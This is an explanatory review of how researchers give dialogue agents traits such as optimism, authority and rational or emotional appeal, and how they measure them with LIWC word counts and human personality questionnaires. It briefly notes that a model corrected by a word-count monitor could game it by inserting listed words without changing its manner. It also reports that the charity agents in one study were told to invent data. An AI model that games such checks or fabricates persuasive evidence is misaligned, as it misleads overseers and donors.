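# Measuring and controlling personality traits in dialogue agents: attitude, authority and reasoning style

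## What a personality trait means in a dialogue agent

A dialogue agent is a program that converses in ordinary language. Nearly all current ones run on a large language model, and their makers can give them a manner, such as cheerful, gloomy, commanding or meek, as well as a job. Psychologists use the word *trait* for a tendency that recurs in how a person speaks and acts and distinguishes that person from others. Researchers who study dialogue agents have borrowed the word, along with many arguments about its meaning.

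Suppose a donor asks a hedgehog hospital whether last year's gift of €20 did any good. The three replies below are invented for illustration. An optimistic, authoritative and rational agent might write:

> Yes, it did. We took in 500 hedgehogs last year and returned 400 of them to the wild. Your €20 paid for four days of care. If you give again, we will save more.

A pessimistic agent, still authoritative and rational, might write:

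> It was not enough. We took in 500 hedgehogs last year and 100 of them died. Your €20 paid for four days of care, and most patients need thirty.

And a pessimistic, submissive and emotional one:

> I think so, and I'm so sorry I can't promise more. I still see the little one who died on Christmas Eve, curled up as if she were asleep. Could you maybe help me again, if it isn't too much trouble?

These replies vary in three traits. *Attitude* runs from optimistic to pessimistic. An optimistic agent leads with the 400 animals that went home from the hospital and a pessimistic one with the 100 that died, though the figures are the same. *Authority* runs from authoritative to submissive. An authoritative agent makes flat statements and says "we", while a submissive one says "I", apologises and asks questions. *On the Effectiveness of Creating Conversational Agent Personalities Through Prompting*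 (Gu, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) gives "must" and "have to" as typical of authoritative language, and "maybe" and "if you don't mind" as typical of submissive language.

*Reasoning style* runs from rational to emotional. Gu and colleagues called the rational end analytical, meaning statistical evidence, and the emotional end affective, meaning details about individuals. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) kept the contrast but called the ends rational and emotional.

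The name "reasoning" is slightly misleading because it describes the kind of appeal in the text, not how the model computes the text. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can still produce an emotional appeal. A rational style also doesn't make a reply true. Genç and colleagues told all their charity agents, both rational and emotional, to make up realistic data or stories.

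### How a language model comes to have a manner

A language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. To write a reply, a program repeatedly picks a likely next token and adds it to the text. Human writing includes the words of optimists, bullies and pedants, so a network that predicts it well must be able to write in many voices.

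In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in the first and longest stage of training, and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. The user's message fills one turn of a script, and the model completes the Assistant's turn. Anthropic's *persona selection model* describes the user as talking to "a character—the Assistant—in an AI-generated story". If this is roughly right, it explains why a line or two of instruction can change the manner of the whole reply, since the instruction changes which character the script seems to call for.

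Such an instruction is a *persona prompt*, which tells the model what character to speak as. For the gloomy, commanding reply above, it could be as short as "You raise money for a hedgehog hospital. You are pessimistic and authoritative. Persuade with statistics." The prompt is added to the text that the model continues, without changing the model's parameters. *Fine-tuning* changes the parameters by training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, here ones with personality labels. *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with training a model from scratch on such data. Training from scratch is the most expensive method, and fine-tuning is still expensive. Prompting is cheap, but its results can be hard to predict. Researchers can also use *steering vectors* to adjust the model's internal activity while it runs, without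 changing the prompt or the parameters.

### What psychology lends

Much of the vocabulary for agents' traits comes from the Big Five, the standard model of human personality. Its dimensions are openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a proneness to anxiety and low mood). Sutcliffe (2024), in *A Survey of Personality, Persona, and Profile in Conversational Agents and Chatbots*, traces the model to Carl Jung's contrast between introverts and extraverts. Hans Eysenck turned that contrast into a numerical scale with a twelve-question test and added two more dimensions. Warren Norman and Lewis Goldberg later arrived at five.

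The evidence for the five personality dimensions came largely from the words people use to describe one another. Psychologists gathered these words and applied factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items whose ratings vary together. They usually measure a person's position on each dimension with a self-report questionnaire, in which the person rates statements such as "I am the life of the party" from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

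Attitude, authority and reasoning style are not on that list, and any match with the five traits is loose. Dregger and colleagues treat assertiveness and positive energy as two facets of extraversion, so an agent that is both authoritative and optimistic would probably score as extraverted, and a Big Five score would not show which setting had produced the result. Reasoning style has no obvious place among the five.

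Psychologists also require more of a human trait than a manner of speaking. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren’t Human*, collect six conditions from the literature. A trait is an internal factor, fairly stable over time and consistent across situations. People differ in it, it influences and predicts what they do, and it summarises their behaviour well. An agent might meet some of these conditions and fail others. Genç and colleagues accept that agents fail the internal condition. In their view, an agent cannot have a personality and can only project, in language, what a person may interpret as one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, are less willing to give up the internal condition, because researchers can inspect and edit the inside of an open model in ways they cannot with a person.

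### Four things that people call an agent's personality

The terms are in some disorder. Sutcliffe notes that authors often write "personality" in one paragraph and "persona" in the next for the same concept. A worse confusion is that "the agent's personality" can refer to any of four things:

- what the designer specified, in a prompt or through training
- what the text shows, meaning the words, appeals and choices that the agent actually produces
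- what the model says of itself when someone gives it a questionnaire
- what users perceive after talking to it

A dialogue agent's personality can be described by its designer's specification, its self-reports, observers' ratings, or records of what it does in structured situations. Psychologists have long distinguished the last three in people, and Liu and colleagues apply the same distinction to language models. The designer's specification has no human counterpart. It is also the easiest of the four to know, which makes it tempting to report it as though it were the outcome.

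A dialogue agent's description of its personality can differ from how it behaves. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), a study in which models played students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), found that the models reliably reported their assigned persona when asked directly but expressed it less well in unscripted conversation. The persona's description is in the model's prompt, so answering questions about it is close to a reading exercise, whereas ordinary conversation may not prompt the model to use it. The study therefore treats the result as a gap between elicitation and expression, not as direct evidence that the model had forgotten an inner persona.

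For *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 500 chatbots with distinct personality designs, gave each a human personality questionnaire, and had people talk to them. The chatbots' answers correlated only weakly with the traits that people perceived. Perceived traits can also differ from those in the text. A donor might well hear grief in "It was not enough" and call that agent emotional, though its argument is based on figures.

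Dregger and colleagues define *artificial personality* as "the relatively stable tendencies and patterns of behaviour of a (AI-based) machine", a definition the lead author first published in 2023. Developers can design these tendencies through language or other channels, and in use they give the impression of an individual social agent. Human personality includes experience as well as behaviour, but this definition leaves out experience because the theory does not assume that machines are conscious. The definition includes design, behaviour and the user's impression, but not self-report.

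Dregger and colleagues add that users perceive a personality even when nobody designed one, so there may be no neutral agent to use as a baseline. No definition can guarantee that a trait is "relatively stable", so whether a given agent's manner lasts has to be measured.

### What a measure has to get right

A trait score can come from a questionnaire, a word count or a panel of readers. Whatever its source, it must be reliable and valid, and it must distinguish the trait from similar ones. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) sets out these requirements for language models in the terms psychologists use for human tests.

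*Reliability* is consistency. If a word count rates an agent as highly authoritative on one batch of ten replies, it should do about the same on the next ten. For questionnaires the usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which expresses how far the items move together:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items. If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the items' variances and alpha is zero. The more they rise and fall together, the more the total varies and the closer alpha comes to 1.

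*Validity* is whether a score reflects what it is supposed to measure. Researchers can compare the score with another measure of the same trait (convergent validity) or with outcomes the trait should predict (criterion validity). For example, if a count of authoritative wording is a valid measure of authority, it should be higher for agents that readers independently judge to be more authoritative.

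A measure can be very reliable without being valid. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) built a questionnaire on which every scale had an alpha of at least .93. Yet the models' scores had an average correlation of only .09 with human ratings of their behaviour (correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation). Unreliable ratings can produce a low correlation, because the expected correlation between two measures cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Contreras checked for this and found that the human ratings had reliabilities between .31 and .62. Those reliabilities would allow correlations of up to .55 to .78, so unreliable ratings do not explain the result.

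*Separation* from other traits, which psychologists call discriminant validity, is particularly difficult with agents. For example, the word "sorry" in the third reply to the donor would raise both a submission score based on apologies and a pessimism score based on negative words. Gu and colleagues had this problem with LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), software that counts the words of a text by psychological category, because the same word can belong to several categories. Serapio-García and colleagues set a numerical threshold for separation. They gave models two Big Five questionnaires and required each trait's correlation with itself across the two to exceed its correlations with the other traits by at least .40 on average.

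Some of the overlap may come from the traits themselves rather than the measures. Genç and colleagues state that attitude, authority and reasoning style are not fully independent. For example, it is hard to write a cheerful reply that does not also sound confident.

Two statistics recur in this literature. A *p-value* is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the trait made no difference; researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below .05. An *effect size* measures how large a difference or relation is, for instance as a correlation or as the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Agents can produce as much text as a study needs, so the study can easily get a tiny p-value for a difference that no reader would notice.

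### Five views of what a trait is

Researchers differ over which of these things to call a trait. Gu and colleagues and Genç and colleagues treat a trait as a pattern of words that a designer chooses to suit the agent's task. Serapio-García and colleagues hold that human personality tests apply to language models, at least to larger, instruction-trained ones, if the scores pass the checks required of human tests. Dregger and colleagues think that dialogue agents need their own trait dimensions, such as serviceability, in addition to the human ones that still apply. Liu and colleagues look for a trait inside the model, as a direction in its internal activity that they can strengthen or weaken, and they judge the result by the model's subsequent behavior. Zierahn and colleagues deny that a model's scores on personality tests reveal a trait in the human sense, however consistent its answers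 are.

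## The view that a trait is a pattern of words chosen for the agent's task

Designers who take this view treat a trait as a pattern of wording, so they can leave aside whether the agent has anything like a character. They pick traits relevant to the agent's task, find the words that people associate with each pole, instruct the agent to use those words, and count them in its replies to check that the instruction worked. For example, a fundraising agent needs a setting for optimism if optimism affects donations, but it doesn't need one for openness to experience unless that also changes how it asks for money.

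### From scripted lines to adjustable settings

The idea is older than language models. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) gave 48 people a problem-solving task to do with a computer. The researchers had written all the computer's lines in advance, in two versions that conveyed the same basic information. The dominant computer made assertions and gave commands, displayed high confidence and always went first. The submissive computer asked questions and made suggestions, displayed low confidence and always went second.

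People rated the dominant computer as more dominant than the submissive one (F = 15.92), and the submissive computer as more submissive (F = 24.74). An F value compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. With 24 people per computer, these values correspond to differences of roughly 1.2 and 1.4 standard deviations, which are large for a change of manner.

Nass and colleagues also predicted that the two computers would not differ in perceived warmth or competence, and found no significant difference in either. That would mean they had changed one trait without changing the others, but the evidence is weak. The gap in warmth was about a third of a standard deviation, and an experiment with 24 people per group will usually miss a real gap of that size.

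A personality test had classified the participants as dominant or submissive. Those who worked with a computer like themselves rated it as more competent (F = 11.60) and were more satisfied with the interaction and with their own performance. So a few simple cues affected how people judged the computer's ability, although the information was the same. But the dominant computer also displayed more confidence and took the first turn, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these cues from the effect of its phrasing.

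Hand-written lines have to be rewritten for each new task. Mairesse and Walker (2007) automated the writing with *PERSONAGE*, a rule-based program that recommends restaurants in New York. The program starts from a list of facts about a restaurant. For Le Marais, the list has a claim (it is the best) and five supporting items: French cuisine, good food, good service, decent decor and a price of $44. The program's 29 parameters, most of them numbers between 0 and 1, determine which facts go into the recommendation and how to word them. Mairesse and Walker chose the settings for introverts and extraverts from psychological studies of how such people talk.

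A verbosity parameter sets how many facts the program includes, low for an introvert and high for an extravert. Several polarity parameters control whether the facts are mostly good or bad, and which kind a sentence emphasizes when it has both. Another parameter inserts negations, so that "nice" becomes "not nasty" for an introvert. Each hedging phrase has its own parameter. Introverts get more of "sort of", "err" and "it seems to me that", while extraverts get more of "really", "actually" and "you know". The program picks a permitted place in the sentence for each hedge ("kind of" has to modify an adjective) and uses the same one at most twice.

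With the introvert settings, PERSONAGE generated "Err... it seems to me that Le Marais isn't as bad as the others." With the extravert settings, it began "I am sure you would like Le Marais, you know" and went on to mention the atmosphere, the servers, the cuisine, the food and the price. Judges rated the first recommendation 1.83 and the second 6.00 on an extraversion scale from 1 to 7.

Three judges rated 240 restaurant recommendations. The 40 with introvert settings averaged 2.96 for extraversion and the 40 with extravert settings averaged 5.98, and 89.2% of these 80 fell on the intended side of the midpoint. Mairesse and Walker had reason to expect a worse result, because the psychological studies had found only weak correlations between wording and personality, and had found them in essays and casual conversation rather than restaurant reviews. The judges could easily recognise a dozen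 weak cues pointing the same way, though a single hedge would not have been enough. They found the other 160 recommendations, which had random settings, less natural than the extravert ones (4.51 against 5.78), probably because the random settings mixed cues from both poles.

One of Mairesse and Walker's results suggests that a trait is more than wording. When they trained a statistical model to predict the judges' ratings, the most important parameter was verbosity, and recommendations with four or more facts seemed more extraverted. Verbosity and polarity change both what the program tells the customer and how it says it, so an introverted recommendation of Le Marais might never mention that the food is good.

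Mairesse and Walker later extended the program to 67 parameters and all the Big Five traits. *Trainable Generation of Personality Traits* (Mairesse and Walker, 2011) reports that people recognised both extremes of every trait in the output of the rule-based version. Mairesse and Walker also came close to stating the task-based view outright in *Towards Personality-Based User Adaptation*, where they proposed a personality for each of several jobs. A tutoring system should be extraverted, agreeable and conscientious. A system that supplies crucial information, such as stock quotes, should be conscientious but neither extraverted nor agreeable, so that it wastes no words on politeness. A system for training psychotherapists should be neurotic, to give them practice. They had not yet tested these hypotheses.

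The rule-based program PERSONAGE has also become a source of training data. Sutcliffe's list of datasets for building neural agents includes one of 88,855 restaurant recommendations that PERSONAGE generated, with Big Five labels.

### Sorting rational appeals from emotional ones

A fundraiser also has to choose between statistics and stories, and neither dominance nor extraversion determines that choice. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) studied how people make it, using 1,017 typed conversations between pairs of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In each, one worker tried to persuade the other to give part of their pay to the charity Save the Children.

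Four research assistants then labelled the sentences in 300 of the conversations, using ten persuasion strategies. A *logical appeal* uses reasoning and evidence, for example to show that a donation will make a tangible difference. An *emotion appeal* tries to arouse a particular feeling by telling a story or evoking empathy, anger or guilt. After practice, the assistants agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement beyond chance) above .70 for every category.

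Logical and emotion appeals would be hard to identify by counting words. One persuader cited a figure of 1,000 children killed or injured in two months, and the assistants labelled this an emotion appeal. The examples of logical appeals include "You should feel proud of the decision you have made today." A program that treated numbers as logical and words about feelings as emotional would mislabel both. Wang and colleagues trained a neural classifier on the labels, and its best version chose the right category for 74.8% of sentences. Its errors included mistaking personal stories, and logical appeals that contained emotional words, for emotion appeals.

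The two appeals also differed in sentiment. On a scale from 0 to 1, a rule-based sentiment analyser gave emotion appeals an average negative score of .22 and a positive score of .10, because persuaders tended to describe sad facts. In logical appeals they used more positive words to describe the good a donation would do. An agent that switches from rational to emotional appeals is therefore likely to sound more pessimistic, even if its attitude setting stays the same.

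Only one strategy, giving practical information about how to donate, had a significant overall link with donating. Wang and colleagues point out that the causation may run the other way, because people who already meant to give were more likely to ask how. Emotion appeals had no significant overall effect on the 252 people in the analysis. They were associated with more donations among more extraverted people, but Wang and colleagues warn against reading much into such interactions in a small dataset. Of the people who agreed in conversation to donate, 88 gave nothing.

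The only system that Wang and colleagues built was the classifier, and every conversation in their dataset was between two people. Gu and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe this work as having produced a persuasive agent. Other researchers built the agents later. For example, *Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue* (2022) describes a chatbot that uses the dataset's categories.

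### How LIWC counts words, and where it fails

Human labelling is slow, so researchers who want to check thousands of replies usually use software. LIWC was developed in response to this problem. In the 1980s, James Pennebaker and colleagues asked people to write about upheavals in their lives and had judges rate the essays. Tausczik and Pennebaker (2010), in *The Psychological Meaning of Words*, recall that the judges disagreed on most dimensions, were slow and expensive, and tended to get depressed when they read depressing stories.

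The program looks up each word of a text in a dictionary and adds one to every category that lists the word. It then divides each count by the total number of words. If 50 words in a speech of 1,000 are on the positive-emotion list, the speech scores 5.0% for positive emotion. Some categories, such as the articles "a", "an" and "the", need no judgement. For the subjective ones, groups of three judges voted on each candidate word, and a word needed two votes to be included. The current version, LIWC-22, has more than 100 dictionaries.

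Four summary scores work differently. They combine several categories by formula and place the text on a scale from 1 to 99. The guide to LIWC describes them as follows:

- *Tone* is positive wording set against negative wording, and a score below 50 suggests a negative tone.
- *Clout* is the social status, confidence or leadership that a speaker displays.
- *Authentic* was at first a measure of honesty, but its makers now think it reflects how little a speaker is monitoring themselves.
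- *Analytic* is the degree to which wording suggests formal, logical thinking.

The trait names can be misleading. *You've Changed* (2025) reports that the Analytic score depends on function words, the small grammatical words such as articles and prepositions, and that its formula came from 50,000 college admission essays. So an agent could fill its replies with statistics without getting a high Analytic score.

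The method's obvious weakness is that LIWC ignores context. Tausczik and Pennebaker say it misses irony, sarcasm and idioms, among other things. In their example, "mad" adds to the anger score even in "I'm mad about him". LIWC also misses negation. The review *Psycholinguistic Analyses in Software Engineering Text* (2025) notes that "This is not good" registers as positive emotion because of "good". If the hedgehog hospital's agent wrote sarcastically, "Oh, wonderful, another hundred dead hedgehogs," the word "wonderful" would raise its score for positive tone.

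The usual defence, that such errors cancel out in a large sample, is reasonable for a novel but much less so for a chat. Over a long text, a cheerful writer who sometimes uses "mad" will also use many happier words. LIWC's *How It Works* advises some scepticism about any text of fewer than 25 to 50 words. The pessimistic, authoritative reply to the hedgehog donor has 29 words, so a single match changes a category's score by 3.4 percentage points. "Care" could be such a match, although in that reply it means veterinary treatment.

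Word categories also lack the internal consistency that psychologists expect of questionnaires. In about 2,800 texts, the articles "a", "an" and "the" had a Cronbach's alpha of only .14, though all three have the same function. Tausczik and Pennebaker argue that the usual standard doesn't suit words, because people avoid repeating themselves, whereas questionnaires are repetitive by design. That seems right, but researchers then lack the usual way to check that a category measures one thing.

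*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) applies LIWC to the explanations models wrote while classifying classroom talk, and finds that words expressing insight and causation help separate correct classifications from wrong ones.

### Eight agents for an invented charity

Gu and colleagues combined these ideas in 2023, using language models instead of scripts and rules. They took attitude, authority and reasoning style from research on charitable giving and online petitions. To find wording that might mark each trait, they ran LIWC on the ten most popular and ten least popular petitions from Avaaz and Change.org. They then grouped the most common categories under the three traits, using earlier studies as a guide.

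Eight agents, one for each combination of three two-pole traits, raised money for an invented charity, the Wildlife Bridge Foundation. Each agent's prompt had four parts. The *task* was to act as a charity solicitor, and the *goal* was to get the other speaker to donate. The *rules* included keeping replies short and giving no web addresses. The *persona* gave the agent a name, described it as optimistic or pessimistic and as authoritative or submissive, and included an instruction to use either emotion or logic-based reasoning to convince the donor.

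PERSONAGE inserted each hedge by rule, so its developers knew which cues were in the text. Here the prompt named the trait and the model chose the words. Counting those words therefore tests whether the language the model produces for an authoritative fundraiser matches what the dictionary classifies as authoritative, and a mismatch could come from a problem with either the model or the dictionary.

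Gu and colleagues sent every agent the same ten donor messages, distilled from pilot conversations, in ten separate sessions. They did this with GPT-3.5 and again with GPT-4, so 16 agents produced 160 conversations and 1,600 replies. Using the same messages makes the agents easy to compare, but it means the donor's messages don't change in response to the agent's replies. In real fundraising, a donor would probably ask a different question after a gloomy reply than after a cheerful one.

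For each LIWC category, Gu and colleagues then fitted a linear regression, an equation that predicts the category's score from the prompt:

M = β0 + β1(Attitude) + β2(Authority) + β3(Reasoning) + β4(Attitude × Authority) + β5(Attitude × Reasoning) + β6(Reasoning × Authority) + β7(Attitude × Authority × Reasoning) + ε

M is the score, for instance for Tone. To read the rest, one has to know which pole of each trait is the high one and what numbers stand for the poles, and Gu and colleagues do not state either. The most natural assumption is that optimistic, authoritative and rational are each 1, and that pessimistic, submissive and emotional are each 0. The coefficients then mean:

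- β0 is the predicted score of the pessimistic, submissive, emotional agent, for which all the other terms are zero.
- β1 is the change in score when that agent becomes optimistic and nothing else changes. β2 and β3 are the same for becoming authoritative and becoming rational.
- β4 is an interaction effect. It is how much larger or smaller the effect of optimism is in an authoritative agent than in a submissive one. β5 and β6 do the same for the other two pairs of traits.
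- β7 is how much the interaction between attitude and authority itself changes when the agent is rational.
- ε is the variation that the prompt does not account for.

For Tone in GPT-4, the coefficient for attitude (β1) was 1.278, and the coefficient for the interaction between attitude and authority (β4) was 0.792. The other interactions involving attitude were not significant, and Gu and colleagues don't report the values of nonsignificant coefficients, so this calculation has to treat them as zero. Making a submissive agent optimistic then raises Tone by 1.278, while making an authoritative agent optimistic raises it by 1.278 + 0.792 = 2.070. The same word in the prompt had about 60% more effect on the agent that was also told to be authoritative, perhaps because a submissive agent's apologies make it sound less cheerful.

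If the poles were instead −1 and +1, another common choice, the two increases would be 2 × (1.278 − 0.792) = 0.972 and 2 × (1.278 + 0.792) = 4.140. Optimism would still have more effect on the authoritative agent, but the effect would now be about four times as large.

An increase of 2 could be large or small, depending on the units. LIWC reports Tone on a scale from 1 to 99, and if the regression used those scores unchanged, two points would be too small for any donor to notice. The coefficient for anxiety words, −0.047, would mean one fewer anxious word in about 2,100. If Gu and colleagues rescaled the scores first, the effects could be much bigger. They define M only as the measure for a category, so the signs and significance of the coefficients are safer to interpret than their sizes.

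### What the counts showed

Gu and colleagues counted a category as distinguishing the poles of a trait if that trait's own coefficient (β1, β2 or β3) was significant. Of the 19 categories they considered relevant, 4 met this test in GPT-3.5 and 12 in GPT-4. Attitude was the clearest trait across the two models, with two significant categories in GPT-3.5 and five in GPT-4. Authority had one in GPT-3.5 and four in GPT-4. Reasoning style had one in GPT-3.5 and three in GPT-4, from a longer list of candidates, and they rated it the weakest.

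GPT-4 was evidently more sensitive to the prompt. Gu and colleagues do not conclude that it expressed the traits better, and the directions of the effects support their caution. The table lists the 12 GPT-4 categories and the direction each should have taken, assuming that optimistic, authoritative and rational are the high poles.

| Trait | LIWC category | Expected | GPT-4 coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
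| Attitude | Tone | up | 1.278 |
| Attitude | Positive tone | up | 0.997 |
| Attitude | Negative tone | down | −0.308 |
| Attitude | Anxiety | down | −0.047 |
| Attitude | Affect (positive and negative together) | unclear | 0.688 |
| Authority | Clout | up | 1.800 |
| Authority | Certitude | up | −0.200 |
| Authority | All-or-none words | up | −0.148 |
| Authority | Assent | down | 0.424 |
| Reasoning style | Cognition | up | 0.527 |
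| Reasoning style | Quantity | up | 0.291 |
| Reasoning style | Emotion | down | 0.159 |

All four attitude categories with a clear prediction changed in the predicted direction. For authority, only Clout did. When the prompt asked for authority, words of certainty and absolutes such as "always" became rarer, while words of assent such as "yes", which Gu and colleagues had taken as a sign of submissiveness, became more common. For reasoning style, the rational agents used more quantity and thought words, but also more emotion words.

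No choice of poles makes every cue change as predicted. Reversing the poles of authority would make certainty, absolutes and assent fit the predictions, but Clout would then rise with submissiveness. Reversing reasoning style would make emotion fit, but cognition and quantity would no longer do so. The GPT-3.5 results have the same problem. Assent rose with authority there too, and the Analytic score, the only significant cue for reasoning style, fell by 1.750 when the agent was supposed to be rational.

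The interactions make the authority results even stranger, because assent rose with authority only in agents that used emotional appeals. With the 0 and 1 coding, asking a pessimistic, emotional GPT-4 agent to be authoritative raised its assent score by 0.424, and asking an optimistic, emotional one raised it by 0.830 (0.424 + 0.406). For rational agents the effect was close to zero (−0.023 for pessimistic ones and 0.037 for optimistic ones). Clout, the only authority cue that changed as expected, had two negative interactions. Adding them to 1.800 gives −0.579 for the optimistic, rational agent, if the unpublished three-way term is near zero, so asking that agent to be authoritative may have made it sound slightly less authoritative.

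A designer who wanted a fundraising agent to be commanding and cheerful and to argue from statistics would therefore learn little from the average effect of the word "authoritative", and would have to test the three traits together.

### How much weight the results can bear

LIWC's categories share words, so some of the 12 results partly count the same evidence more than once. Every anger word is also a negative-emotion word and an emotion word, and "celebrate" counts as both positive emotion and achievement. LIWC calculates Tone from positive and negative tone. The five attitude results are therefore closer to one finding, that the optimistic agents used happier words, than to five.

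Gu and colleagues illustrate the overlap between word categories with two examples from GPT-3.5. An optimistic, authoritative, rational agent described itself as someone who "deeply cares about the welfare of animals", and its emotional counterpart wrote that "it breaks my heart to see their habitats destroyed". Both sentences contain words from the rational, emotional, optimistic and pessimistic lists. A reader might add that the rational agent's sentence offers no statistics, and that the agent describing heartbreak was meant to be an optimist. Gu and colleagues recommend that future studies measure how many words the categories share.

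Some of the significant results are probably due to chance. The published results cover 144 tests, with four coefficients for each of 18 trait-category pairings in two models. If the prompts had no effect, about seven tests would be significant at the .05 level. The actual number was 31, so the prompts had some effect, but the results don't show which of the 31 are flukes. A stricter threshold helps a little. Five of the 12 GPT-4 categories were significant at the .01 level, including Clout and four of the five for attitude, but none for reasoning style.

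The regressions also left much of the variation in scores unexplained. R², the share of the variation in a score that the equation accounts for, was between .08 and .40 for every GPT-4 category except assent. For Tone it was .283, so the three traits did not account for about 70% of the variation in how positive the replies sounded. Assent had an R² of .967 in GPT-4 and .987 in GPT-3.5. Taken literally, these values mean that the persona settings almost completely determined how often an agent said "yes", which would be remarkable in free text. The high values look more like an artefact of the short replies and the fixed script than a finding about authority.

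The larger gap is that no donor or other reader judged the agents. Nass and colleagues asked people how dominant the computer seemed, and Mairesse and Walker had judges rate every recommendation. Both studies tested the impression the words made, whereas Gu and colleagues used word counts as the test. The drop in certainty words might mean that GPT-4's authoritative agents failed to sound authoritative. It might equally mean that confident fundraisers don't need to say "definitely", in which case the agents did sound authoritative and the dictionary measured the trait wrongly. Only readers could settle this, and some of the same researchers later tested these three traits on people in the 2026 charity experiment by Genç and colleagues.

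The remaining findings are fairly modest. In late 2023, a single adjective in a prompt reliably made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sound more positive or more negative. It also changed the wording associated with authority in GPT-4, though not as the researchers had predicted. The choice between rational and emotional appeals had only a slight effect on word counts. This last result may reflect the measure more than the models, since the human coders in *Persuasion for Good* had to label a casualty figure as emotional.

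### Three proposed remedies

Gu and colleagues end with three suggestions for designers, none of which they tested. The easiest is to use several synonyms in the prompt, so that an agent is "optimistic, positive, and hopeful" rather than just "optimistic". They expect this to give the trait more weight and make it last longer. PERSONAGE offers some indirect support, since its weak cues became recognisable when combined. The risk is that synonyms never match exactly. "Hopeful" expresses a little less certainty than "optimistic", so a designer who adds it may change the agent's authority as well as its attitude.

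They also suggest repeating the persona part of the prompt at intervals during the conversation, in case the agent drifts away from it. Every conversation had ten turns in the same order, so they could have checked their data for drift, but their regression has no term for turn number. Other researchers have since tested drift directly.

The most ambitious proposal is to run LIWC on the agent's replies as it produces them and correct the model whenever the counts move away from the intended trait. Something similar is feasible for large samples. *You've Changed* uses LIWC scores, among other features, to detect whether a provider has modified a language model that outsiders can access only through its replies. A live monitor would have far less text to work with. A single ambiguous word could easily change the counts for one short reply, so the monitor would have to pool several replies and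 would detect drift late.

The monitor would also have to correct the right counts. Based on the GPT-4 results, a monitor that treated assent as submissive would keep pushing the authoritative, emotional agents to say "yes" less often, even if no donor had found them meek. If the feedback were strong enough, the model could easily satisfy it by adding words from the right list without changing how the reply comes across. PERSONAGE's random settings produced roughly that kind of text, full of cues that did not belong together, and the judges found it the least natural of all.

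## The view that human personality tests apply to language models

Gu and colleagues could count an agent's words, but they had no independent check on whether those words indicated authority or optimism. Psychologists have a similar problem with people, because nobody can observe extraversion directly. They address it by writing questionnaires and testing them for reliability and validity. Serapio-García and colleagues, based largely at Cambridge and Google DeepMind, apply the same checks to language models. They argue that if a model's scores pass, the scores are meaningful, and researchers can use them to adjust a trait as well as to describe it.

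Their preprint dates from 2023, and they later extended the work to models as recent as GPT-4o. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in December 2025, according to *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), an article from Gates Cambridge, the scholarship programme that supports the first author.

### Why a human test might work on a model

Serapio-García and colleagues use "synthetic" personality in a narrow sense, to mean a pattern in a model's output under particular prompts. In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) similarly assume that models acquire traits, "metaphorically speaking", from the human text in their training data.

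The argument for this view rests on the *lexical hypothesis*, the idea that people coin words for the differences in character that matter to them, so the most important differences end up as single words. Psychologists arrived at the Big Five largely by analysing such words. A language model learns from a vast amount of the same language, in which people described as talkative are also often described as energetic and seldom as timid.

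Models have evidently learned a good deal about how people's answers to personality questions correlate. In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and other models predicted these correlations better than the vast majority of laypeople and academic experts. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, models received the Big Five answers of 816 people and filled in nine other psychological scales as those people. The correlations between scales in the models' answers closely matched the human ones (R² above .88).

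These results explain why a model's answers might be consistent with one another, as a person's are. They also mean that a model could give consistent answers in almost any character, so linking the answers to an agent's behavior requires further evidence.

### Putting one item to a model

Serapio-García and colleagues used two Big Five questionnaires. The longer one, the IPIP-NEO, has 300 items, 60 for each trait, and the Big Five Inventory has 44. Eleven other scales, which measured related characteristics such as aggression and creativity, brought the total to 419 items.

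Each item went to the model in a separate prompt, so that no answer could influence the next. The prompt began with an instruction to respond as the person in a short biography, for example someone who likes mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter. A lead-in such as "Thinking about the statement" followed, then the item and a rating scale, usually from 1 to 5.

The researchers collected only a rating from each model, not a written answer. Where they had access to a model's probabilities, they compared how likely it was to continue the prompt with "1", "2" and so on, and recorded the most likely rating. For the other models, they used software that restricted the output to the permitted ratings.

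Suppose the item is "I see myself as someone who is talkative", and the model's probabilities for the ratings 1 to 5 are .02, .08, .15, .45 and .30 (invented numbers). The recorded answer is 4. The test treats talkativeness as a sign of extraversion, so the item adds 4 to the extraversion score.

Questionnaires also contain items that describe the opposite pole, such as "is quiet". Agreement now indicates low extraversion, so the scorer reverses the answer:

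item score = 6 − answer

If the most likely answer to "is quiet" is 2, the reversed item score is 6 − 2 = 4. The trait score is the average of the item scores, which for these two items is 4.0. Reversal keeps a respondent from getting a high trait score by agreeing with everything. A model that answered 4 to both items would get item scores of 4 and 2 and a trait score of 3, the middle of the scale.

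### Many respondents from one model

A model given one prompt yields only one score per trait, which isn't enough to calculate a correlation. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore combined 50 biographies with five lead-ins and five wordings of the rating scale to create 1,250 simulated respondents. Each respondent took every test, which produced 523,750 answers per model.

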